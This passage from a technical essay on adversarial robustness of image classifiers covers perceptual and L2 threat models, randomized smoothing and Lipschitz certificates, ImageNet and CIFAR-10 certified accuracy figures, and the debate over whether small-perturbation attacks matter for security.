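A classifier trained only against L2 attacks has little protection against spatial ones, but PAT helps a great deal. On ImageNet-100, PAT with AlexNet doubled the accuracy against all five attacks and matched L2 training on both unaltered pictures and L2 attacks. On CIFAR-10, PAT was less accurate than L2 training against L2 attacks, by 12.9 percentage points when it used its own network and 14.5 points when it used AlexNet.

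PAT has less of an advantage over training on several attacks at once. On CIFAR-10, training against whichever known attack did the most damage to each picture gave 21.4 per cent accuracy against all four attacks and 84.0 per cent on unaltered pictures, almost the same as PAT with its own network. But PAT took a quarter of the time and didn't need to know the attacks in advance.

The best accuracy against LPA was still only 9.8 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 2.4 per cent on ImageNet-100. PAT gives useful protection against several narrower attacks, but its classifiers are far from robust within the LPIPS ball.

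### Letting the allowed set depend on the image

A fixed ball treats all perturbations of equal length alike. For this reason, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues argue in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that no radius can be right. They call a perturbation safe if it preserves the true label and unsafe if it changes it. Their example applies two perturbations of equal size to a photograph of a rose hip. One is random noise, and the other moves the photograph towards a picture of a different class. When both are large enough, the noisy picture still shows a rose hip but the other no longer does.

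If the ball includes both pictures, a classifier that gives every image in it the same label is wrong about the one that has changed class. A ball small enough to exclude that picture also excludes the noisy one, which a good classifier should still recognise. The example uses L∞ distance, but the argument applies equally to L2.

Their remedy, *projected displacement*, measures how far a perturbation moves the image towards other classes. From each other class they select 50 representative training images. For each selected image z, they calculate the direction u = (z − x)/‖z − x‖₂ and half the distance to it, h = ½‖z − x‖₂. The threat of a perturbation δ is the largest value of

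max(δ · u, 0) / h

over all the selected images. A threat of 1 means that the perturbation has moved halfway to one of them.

Suppose x = (0.2, 0.5) and the only image from another class is z = (1.0, 0.5). Then u = (1, 0) and h = 0.4. The perturbations (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.3) have the same L2 length, but the first has a threat of 0.75 and the second has a threat of 0. The allowed set is convex, so an attack can project back onto it much as PGD does with an L2 ball. With an LPIPS ball, the projection is only approximate.

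Muthukumar and colleagues tested projected displacement on 5,000 ImageNet photographs with 30 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and noise, at five strengths. They used the differences between pictures of different classes as unsafe changes. Many harmless corruptions were as large in L∞ as the unsafe changes. Projected displacement separated most of these corruptions from the unsafe changes about as well as DreamSim, a learned distance fine-tuned on human judgements, and did so without a pretrained network.

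This test is fairly easy for the measure because the unsafe changes replace one whole picture with another, which is close to how the measure defines danger. The test doesn't show whether the measure would detect a small edit that turns one digit into another. The measure also wrongly flags some harmless changes. In the rose hip example, a motion blur that preserves the label scores 1.30, above the threshold of 1.

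Projected displacement doesn't measure visibility either, because a perturbation perpendicular to all the selected directions has zero threat even if it covers the picture in obvious noise. The measure is therefore better suited to checking that the true label stays the same than to showing that nobody sees the change.

### Attacks on the measure itself

Muthukumar and colleagues object that learned distances are vulnerable to adversarial attacks because they come from neural networks. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) says the same of LPIPS and DreamSim. An attacker might make a tiny pixel change that greatly increases the measured distance, or a visible change that barely increases it. The second case is more serious for a threat model, because the ball would then contain images that look different from the original.

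Researchers have responded by making the measures more robust. R-LPIPS applies adversarial training to LPIPS. The 2025 paper builds distances from adversarially trained versions of CLIP, a network that matches images with captions. LipSim uses a network whose output can't change by more than the L2 distance between its inputs, which provably limits how much a small perturbation can alter the score.

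LipSim's guarantee relies on the L2 ball that learned distances were meant to improve on. It also addresses only part of the objection, because it limits how much small pixel changes can alter the distance but doesn't ensure that a large visible change produces a large distance. A measure that gave every pair of images a distance of zero would satisfy the same limit.

In Laidlaw and colleagues' study, LPIPS correlated strongly with human judgements even though two of the seven attacks searched LPIPS balls directly, which is some evidence that the measure holds up under attack. However, those attacks were designed to fool a classifier. An attacker who looked for visible changes with a small LPIPS distance might find more cases where the measure fails.

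### How recent papers describe their perturbations

Some papers from 2025 and 2026 report SSIM and LPIPS beside the norm and avoid claiming invisibility. Most of them use L∞ budgets, but describing visibility poses the same problem. In *RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025), a test set for detectors of AI-generated pictures, the average LPIPS distance rises from 0.09 to 0.24 and 0.40, and SSIM falls from 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.47, as the L∞ limit rises from 8 to 16 and 32 grey levels. Eddoubi and colleagues say that a low LPIPS value supports a claim of low measured distortion but not a claim of "human imperceptibility", and they don't call their perturbations imperceptible.

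Khanmohammadi and colleagues compare their adversarial images with harmless edits. The adversarial images have an average LPIPS distance of 0.067, compared with 0.006 for light JPEG compression and 0.074 for the two-pixel crop. The researchers make "no claim of invisibility" and acknowledge that some of the changes are perceptible on close inspection. LPIPS distances also vary widely between pictures, reaching 0.385 under the same limit of 8 grey levels.

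A stricter approach is to limit LPIPS as well as the norm. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026), which is about protecting published pictures from image generators, combines an L∞ limit of 2 grey levels with an LPIPS constraint. It reports a PSNR of 45.1 dB, an SSIM of 0.990 and an LPIPS distance of 0.010. That PSNR would correspond to an L2 norm of 2.2 on a 224 × 224 photograph, which is within the customary budget.

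*Unlearnable Faces* (2026) reports all three measures but calls every perturbation in its comparison imperceptible at native resolution. One method with an L2 budget changes some values by up to 43.7 grey levels, while the others have an L∞ limit of 8. In the one-second comparisons, people often noticed changes at that L∞ limit. Those comparisons used different pictures and viewing conditions, but the result makes a general claim of imperceptibility hard to accept without a test on people.

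Images can score high on pixel-based measures and still have visible damage. *NullSwap* (2025) found lighting and blurring artefacts in images with a PSNR above 38 dB and an SSIM of about 0.95, and these images had worse LPIPS values than NullSwap's own. Low scores can also be misleading. *Anti-I2V* (2026) changes colours in a way it describes as less noticeable to people, but its SSIM of 0.80 is the lowest of the six methods it compares. Its LPIPS distance is in the middle.

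Researchers have no agreed LPIPS threshold for calling a change invisible. The 2026 paper on detectors of AI-generated images calls its attack with an LPIPS distance of 0.24 "reasonably imperceptible". Eddoubi and colleagues report the same average distance at a limit of 16 grey levels and call the changes clearly measurable. Sharif and colleagues recommend that researchers test their images on people as well as report similarity scores.

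## Why is the L2 ball still used, and how well do models withstand it?

Engineers knew that squared error was a poor measure of how different two images look to people before anyone used it to limit attacks on neural networks. The L2 ball is still used mainly because it is easy to compute with and to prove things about.

### Reasons that have nothing to do with eyesight

Easy projection is a reason to prefer L2 to L1, but not to prefer it to L∞. An attack such as PGD can return to the L2 ball by rescaling the whole perturbation. Under L∞, the attacker only has to cut any change larger than ε down to ε. Under L1, the attacker has to calculate how much to shrink the changes, shrink each one by that amount, and set any smaller change to zero.

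L2 has a clearer advantage in searches for the shortest perturbation. The gradient of ‖δ‖₂² is 2δ, so each step of the search shrinks all the changes. Under L∞, a gradient step shrinks only the largest change.

The L2 ball also stays the same when the axes are rotated. The perturbation (0.3, 0.3) has an L2 norm of 0.42 and an L∞ norm of 0.3. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same perturbation becomes (0.42, 0). Its L2 norm is still 0.42, but its L∞ norm has risen to 0.42. The only linear maps that preserve all L1 or L∞ norms are those that reorder the values or flip their signs.

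Gaussian noise has the same symmetry. If each of the d values receives independent noise with standard deviation σ, the probability density of the whole noise list z is

(2πσ²)^(−d/2) · e^(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)).

The density of the Gaussian noise z depends only on z's L2 norm, so noise of a given length is equally likely to point in any direction. No other distribution with independent values has this property. A programmer can therefore generate such noise by drawing an independent random number for each value.

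### Certifying a ball with random noise

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used this symmetry to prove that a classifier's answer stays the same throughout an L2 ball. They start with any classifier f and build a *smoothed* classifier g, whose answer for an image x is the label that f most often gives to noisy copies of x. Their procedure for one image is:

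1. Make 100 copies of x, add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each, and let f label them. The most common label becomes the candidate.
2. Make another 100,000 noisy copies and count how many get the candidate label.
3. From this count, calculate a lower bound p on the probability that f gives a noisy copy that label. The bound has at most a 0.1 per cent chance of being too high.
4. If p is above one half, return the label with the certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

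Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below t. Its inverse, Φ⁻¹(p), is the t for which that probability is p. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 for p = 0.5, 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 2.33 for p = 0.99. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the certified radius is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and f gives A to a share p of the noisy copies. An attacker moves the image by δ. The f that is easiest to fool this way has a flat boundary at right angles to δ, with B on the far side. Along δ, the noise is an ordinary one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, so the boundary must be σΦ⁻¹(p) away from x. After the move, the share of copies that get A is

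Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖₂/σ).

In the example, a perturbation of length 0.3 can lower this share from 90 per cent to 75 per cent at worst, and the lower bound reaches 50 per cent at length 0.64. The calculation gives the same answer in every direction, so the certified set is a ball. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the ball can't be made larger, because for any longer perturbation there is some f with the same p for which the label changes.

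The noise is far larger than the attacks it protects against. On a 224 × 224 colour photograph, noise with σ = 0.5 has a typical L2 norm of 194, about 300 times the certified radius of 0.64. But it moves the image by only about 0.5 in any one direction, and the proof depends only on movement in the direction of the attack.

A radius of 0.64 is small on such a photograph. If every value changes by the same amount, the certificate covers changes of at most 0.4 grey levels each, which rounding would erase when the picture is saved. Alternatively, it covers a change of one grey level in up to 26,700 values, or 18 per cent of them, or a change of 163 levels in a single value.

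Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise. If a photograph is four times as wide and as tall, averaging each 4 × 4 block of pixels reduces the standard deviation of the noise to a quarter, so σ can be about four times as large for the same damage to the content. The certified radius then grows in proportion to the width. Enlarging a picture also increases the L2 norm of a change to it in the same proportion.

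The certificate applies to g, not to f, and g takes a lot of computation to run. Certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting from 100 noisy copies, without a certificate, took 0.15 seconds. An attacker may also be able to use a perturbation inside the certified radius to make the prediction procedure abstain, because the votes can become nearly tied before the label changes.

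### Bounding how fast the output can change

A classifier can also be certified without noise. Suppose it chooses between two labels by the sign of a score s(x), and the score never changes by more than K times the L2 distance the image moves. K is then a *Lipschitz constant* of the score, and the certified radius is |s(x)|/K. If the score is 0.8 and K is 1, the radius is 0.8, because no shorter perturbation can bring the score to zero. With more labels, the certified radius is the smallest of those found by comparing the chosen label with each of the others.

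It is hard to find a K that is valid but not far too large. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers gives a valid bound, but small overestimates compound. If the bound for each of 32 layers is 10 per cent too high, the product is 21 times too high and the certified radius is 21 times too small.

Designers can avoid this by building the network from layers that preserve L2 distances exactly. The symmetry of L2 lets these layers rotate the list of numbers passing through them in any way without changing its length. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) combine such rotations with small sideways shifts and an operation that replaces some numbers with their absolute values. They use shifts because, as they prove, a filter applied to a single channel preserves all L2 distances only if it shifts the picture, possibly also reversing the sign of every value. Blurring, for example, shrinks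 some distances. Their networks have up to 2 billion parameters.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that these certificates take a single pass through the network, while smoothing needs thousands. They are also certain, whereas a smoothing certificate has a small chance of being false. Hu and colleagues consider even a 0.1 per cent chance too high for security-critical uses, but the same classifiers mislabel unaltered pictures far more often than that.

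The two methods are closely related. Later work cited by Cohen and colleagues showed that Φ⁻¹ of the smoothed classifier's probability for a label has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Dividing Φ⁻¹(p) by 1/σ gives σΦ⁻¹(p), the radius from smoothing.

### How well do current models withstand L2 changes?

Robust accuracy can overestimate a classifier's robustness, because a better attack may fool the classifier on more images. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly with a certified radius at least as large as the budget. It can only underestimate robustness, apart from the small risk of a false certificate in smoothing.

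On CIFAR-10 at the usual L2 budget of 0.5, the top-ranked classifiers in early 2025 had a robust accuracy of roughly 80 to 86 per cent under AutoAttack, and they classified more than 90 per cent of unaltered images correctly. Newer classifiers may have done better.

For comparison, the best robust accuracy in RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking for L∞ changes of 8 grey levels was 73.7 per cent in April 2026. A lower figure is expected, because that limit allows perturbations up to 3.5 times as long in L2. Such scores can also depend on the attack used. One classifier in the same ranking scored 75.3 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to its defence reduced this to 73.1 per cent.

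ImageNet has no comparable L2 score, because the public ranking uses an L∞ limit of 4 grey levels. The top score in that ranking was about 60 per cent in 2024, but we can't infer from it how the same classifiers would do at an L2 budget of 3, which allows larger changes to individual values.

Certificates are more informative about L2 on ImageNet. In *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) start from a version of smoothing that removes most of the noise before classification. A diffusion model, a network trained to estimate the noise in a picture, cleans each noisy copy in one step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The proof still applies because it assumes nothing about f, so f can be a denoiser followed by a classifier.

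The denoiser's errors can make a picture unlike anything the classifier saw in training. Hedayatnia and colleagues therefore search for noise that, once the denoiser removes it, leaves a picture the classifier gets wrong, and they train the classifier on those pictures. The table compares their certified accuracy on ImageNet with that of the 2019 smoothing method and the Lipschitz networks of 2026. Accuracy on unaltered photographs is in brackets.

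| L2 radius | Grey levels per value, if even (arithmetic) | Smoothing, Cohen and colleagues | Denoised smoothing, Hedayatnia and colleagues | Lipschitz network, Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 0.09 | – | – | 41% (57%) |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 49% (67%) | 74% (79%) | – |
| 1 | 0.66 | 37% (57%) | 64% (79%) | 22% (41%) |
| 2 | 1.3 | 19% (57%) | 40% (68%) | – |
| 3 | 2.0 | 12% (44%) | 29% (68%) | – |

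At the usual ImageNet budget of 3, certified accuracy more than doubled between 2019 and 2025, but only to 29 per cent. That figure has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way, because Hedayatnia and colleagues tested only 100 ImageNet photographs. They also used large networks, a diffusion model with 552 million parameters and a classifier with 87 million, and each certificate needed about 10,000 noisy copies of the photograph.

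A radius of 3 is also close to the largest that 10,000 copies can certify. With σ = 1, it requires p to be at least 0.9987. By calculation, no more than three of the copies can get a different label.

On CIFAR-10, the denoising method certified 62.8 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.5 and 46.6 per cent at 1. SmoothAdv, a 2019 method that trains on attacks against the smoothed classifier, had reached 63.4 per cent at 0.5, compared with 43 per cent for the original method. All these figures come from networks of the same modest size, so larger networks may do better.

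Hu and colleagues give their CIFAR-10 results at smaller radii. With extra generated training pictures, their largest Lipschitz network certified 81.7 per cent of pictures at a radius of 0.14 and 55.8 per cent at 0.42. Its certified accuracy at 0.5 can't exceed 55.8 per cent, because certified accuracy never rises as the radius grows. Smoothing therefore leads at the usual CIFAR-10 budget, as it does on ImageNet, but the Lipschitz network classified 92.7 per cent of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, compared with 75.2 per cent for the denoising method.

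At a budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, the best robust accuracy is about 20 points above these certified results. Attacks that nobody has found yet may explain some of the gap, but the classifiers also differ, and certificates are conservative. For instance, a smoothing certificate covers the whole ball, including points with pixel values below 0 or above 1, which no attacker can use.

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) still lists smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best certified defences against L2 perturbations. But *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) points out that smoothing certifies only against small attacks, and that even this lowers accuracy on unaltered pictures.

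### Protection outside the ball

An L2 certificate also covers any L1 or L∞ ball that fits inside the L2 ball. An L1 ball of the same radius always fits, but an L∞ ball must be much smaller. On CIFAR-10, a certified L2 radius of 0.5 covers L∞ changes of up to 2.3 grey levels, compared with the usual 8.

The usual L1 budgets are much larger than the L2 ones. On MNIST, an attacker with an L1 budget of 10 can turn ten black pixels white. This change has an L2 norm of 3.2, so it lies outside the usual L2 ball of radius 2. Spreading the same L1 budget evenly over 25 or more pixels keeps the change inside the ball. L2 training therefore covers the part of the L1 ball where small changes are spread over many pixels, but L1 attackers usually do better by concentrating their changes on a few.

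Even so, *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers* cites a finding by Yang and colleagues that converting L2 guarantees from Gaussian smoothing can give state-of-the-art certified accuracy under L∞. This is mostly because large L∞ budgets are so hard to certify. An L2 certificate would need a radius of 6.1, twice the largest in the table, to cover changes of up to 4 grey levels on a 224 × 224 photograph.

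Symmetric Gaussian noise certifies only L2 balls. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes research on regions of other shapes as a response to this limitation. Other kinds of noise certify other shapes; Laplace noise, for example, gives guarantees under L1.

Classifiers can also resist changes that no certificate covers, though not reliably. The CIFAR-10 classifier that Laidlaw and colleagues trained against L2 attacks withstood recolouring somewhat better than it withstood L2 attacks. Recolouring can easily move a picture further than the L2 budget allows, so some protection extended beyond the ball. But the same classifier did very badly against spatial attacks, which move image content, so L2 training does not remove the need to test against them.

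### Do real attackers need small changes?

In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) argue that research on small perturbations has little to do with security. They sort attackers by what an altered input must preserve and look for realistic cases of each kind.

| What the input must preserve | Example |
|---|---|
| The exact appearance of a given original | No compelling case found |
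| The content of a given original | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright filter |
| A believable appearance | Wearing a disguise that fools face recognition and doesn't alarm the guards |
| Some message or function | Sending an advertisement past a spam filter |
| Nothing | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

Research on L2 attacks usually assumes that the attacker receives a randomly chosen picture and may change it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues found no real system whose attackers are restricted this way. For example, someone streaming a pirated boxing match can crop the picture or add a border because viewers don't mind, and a spammer can design an image from scratch.

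They apply the same reasoning to the stop sign, a popular example in papers on attacks. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign could design a subtle pattern for it, but this takes expertise and may not work on the car's actual software. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them over.

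In the "test set attack", the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier by lowering accuracy on such pictures. The Lipschitz network certified at radius 1 on ImageNet mislabels 59 per cent of unaltered photographs, so the attacker would need fewer than two tries on average. The denoised smoothing classifier at the same radius mislabels 21 per cent, so the attacker would need about five.

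Gilmer and colleagues also tested a well-known MNIST defence, by Mądry and colleagues, that nobody had broken within its L∞ limit of 0.3. When they changed only background pixels, by any amount, the classifier's accuracy fell to zero, although the digit was still easy to read. Drawing a line across the digit at a random angle also fooled the classifier, after a median of six attempts and with no knowledge of the network. Mądry and colleagues had never claimed that their defence would withstand such changes, but someone trying to get a forbidden picture past a filter could use them.

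Borji adds that a perturbation needs to be faint only if a person will inspect the image. A company that checks millions of faces automatically has nobody inspecting each one, so an attacker can submit an obviously strange image. Borji would allow any change that preserves the true label, and would plot accuracy against the size of the change instead of reporting accuracy at one small radius.

For security, this criticism is largely convincing. It is weakest where attackers don't need a change to be invisible but would benefit if it were. Gilmer and colleagues acknowledge that a less noticeable attack may be easier to deny or may work for longer before anyone detects it. Since 2018, researchers have developed perturbations that people can add to their own photographs to keep image generators or face recognition from using them. These users want the picture to look the same, which is close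 to the case Gilmer and colleagues found no good example of. Much of that work uses L∞ budgets, though, so it supports small perturbations in general more than L2 in particular.

### The ball as a minimum test

Defenders of the L2 ball can reply that it sets a minimum standard. If a classifier changes its answer when a photograph of a dog changes by two grey levels per value, it isn't recognising dogs the way people do, whether or not an attacker would exploit this. The ball is also small and exactly defined, so researchers can compare results and sometimes prove them. Because the changed picture is so close to a correctly labelled one, there is little room to dispute the right answer.

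Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2018 critique, partly disagrees in it with the others. He argues that ordinary test sets don't represent the conditions a classifier will meet in use, and that for security it matters whether errors are easy to find, repeatable and shared between networks. Small-norm attacks reliably find such errors, even though the misclassified images are a negligible share of all possible images. He also defends research on small perturbations as basic science that may help security later.

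In his view, how much ordinary accuracy to give up depends on how often attackers are present. If a share q of inputs comes from attackers, overall accuracy is

(1 − q) × ordinary accuracy + q × robust accuracy.

Suppose an undefended ImageNet classifier correctly labels 85 per cent of unaltered photographs and none that an attacker has altered. At an L2 budget of 1, the denoised smoothing classifier has an ordinary accuracy of 79 per cent and a certified accuracy of 64 per cent, so it does better overall once attackers alter more than about 9 per cent of inputs. The Lipschitz network has an ordinary accuracy of 41 per cent and a certified accuracy of 22 per cent, so it does better only when they alter more than about 66 per cent. Certified accuracy is a lower bound on accuracy under attack, so the true thresholds may be lower, but few systems have most of their inputs altered by attackers.

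The minimum-test argument is a sound reason to take failures seriously, provided the true label stays the same throughout the ball. That is a safe assumption for CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5 but less so for untidy MNIST digits at a radius of 2. The argument gives no reason to trust a classifier that passes. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the L∞ benchmark began as a toy problem, and its inventors hoped that a solution would carry over to other problems. The most successful defences instead trained directly on the benchmark, and their robustness did not seem to carry over to other kinds of attack. The L2-trained classifier that fails under small spatial shifts has the same problem.
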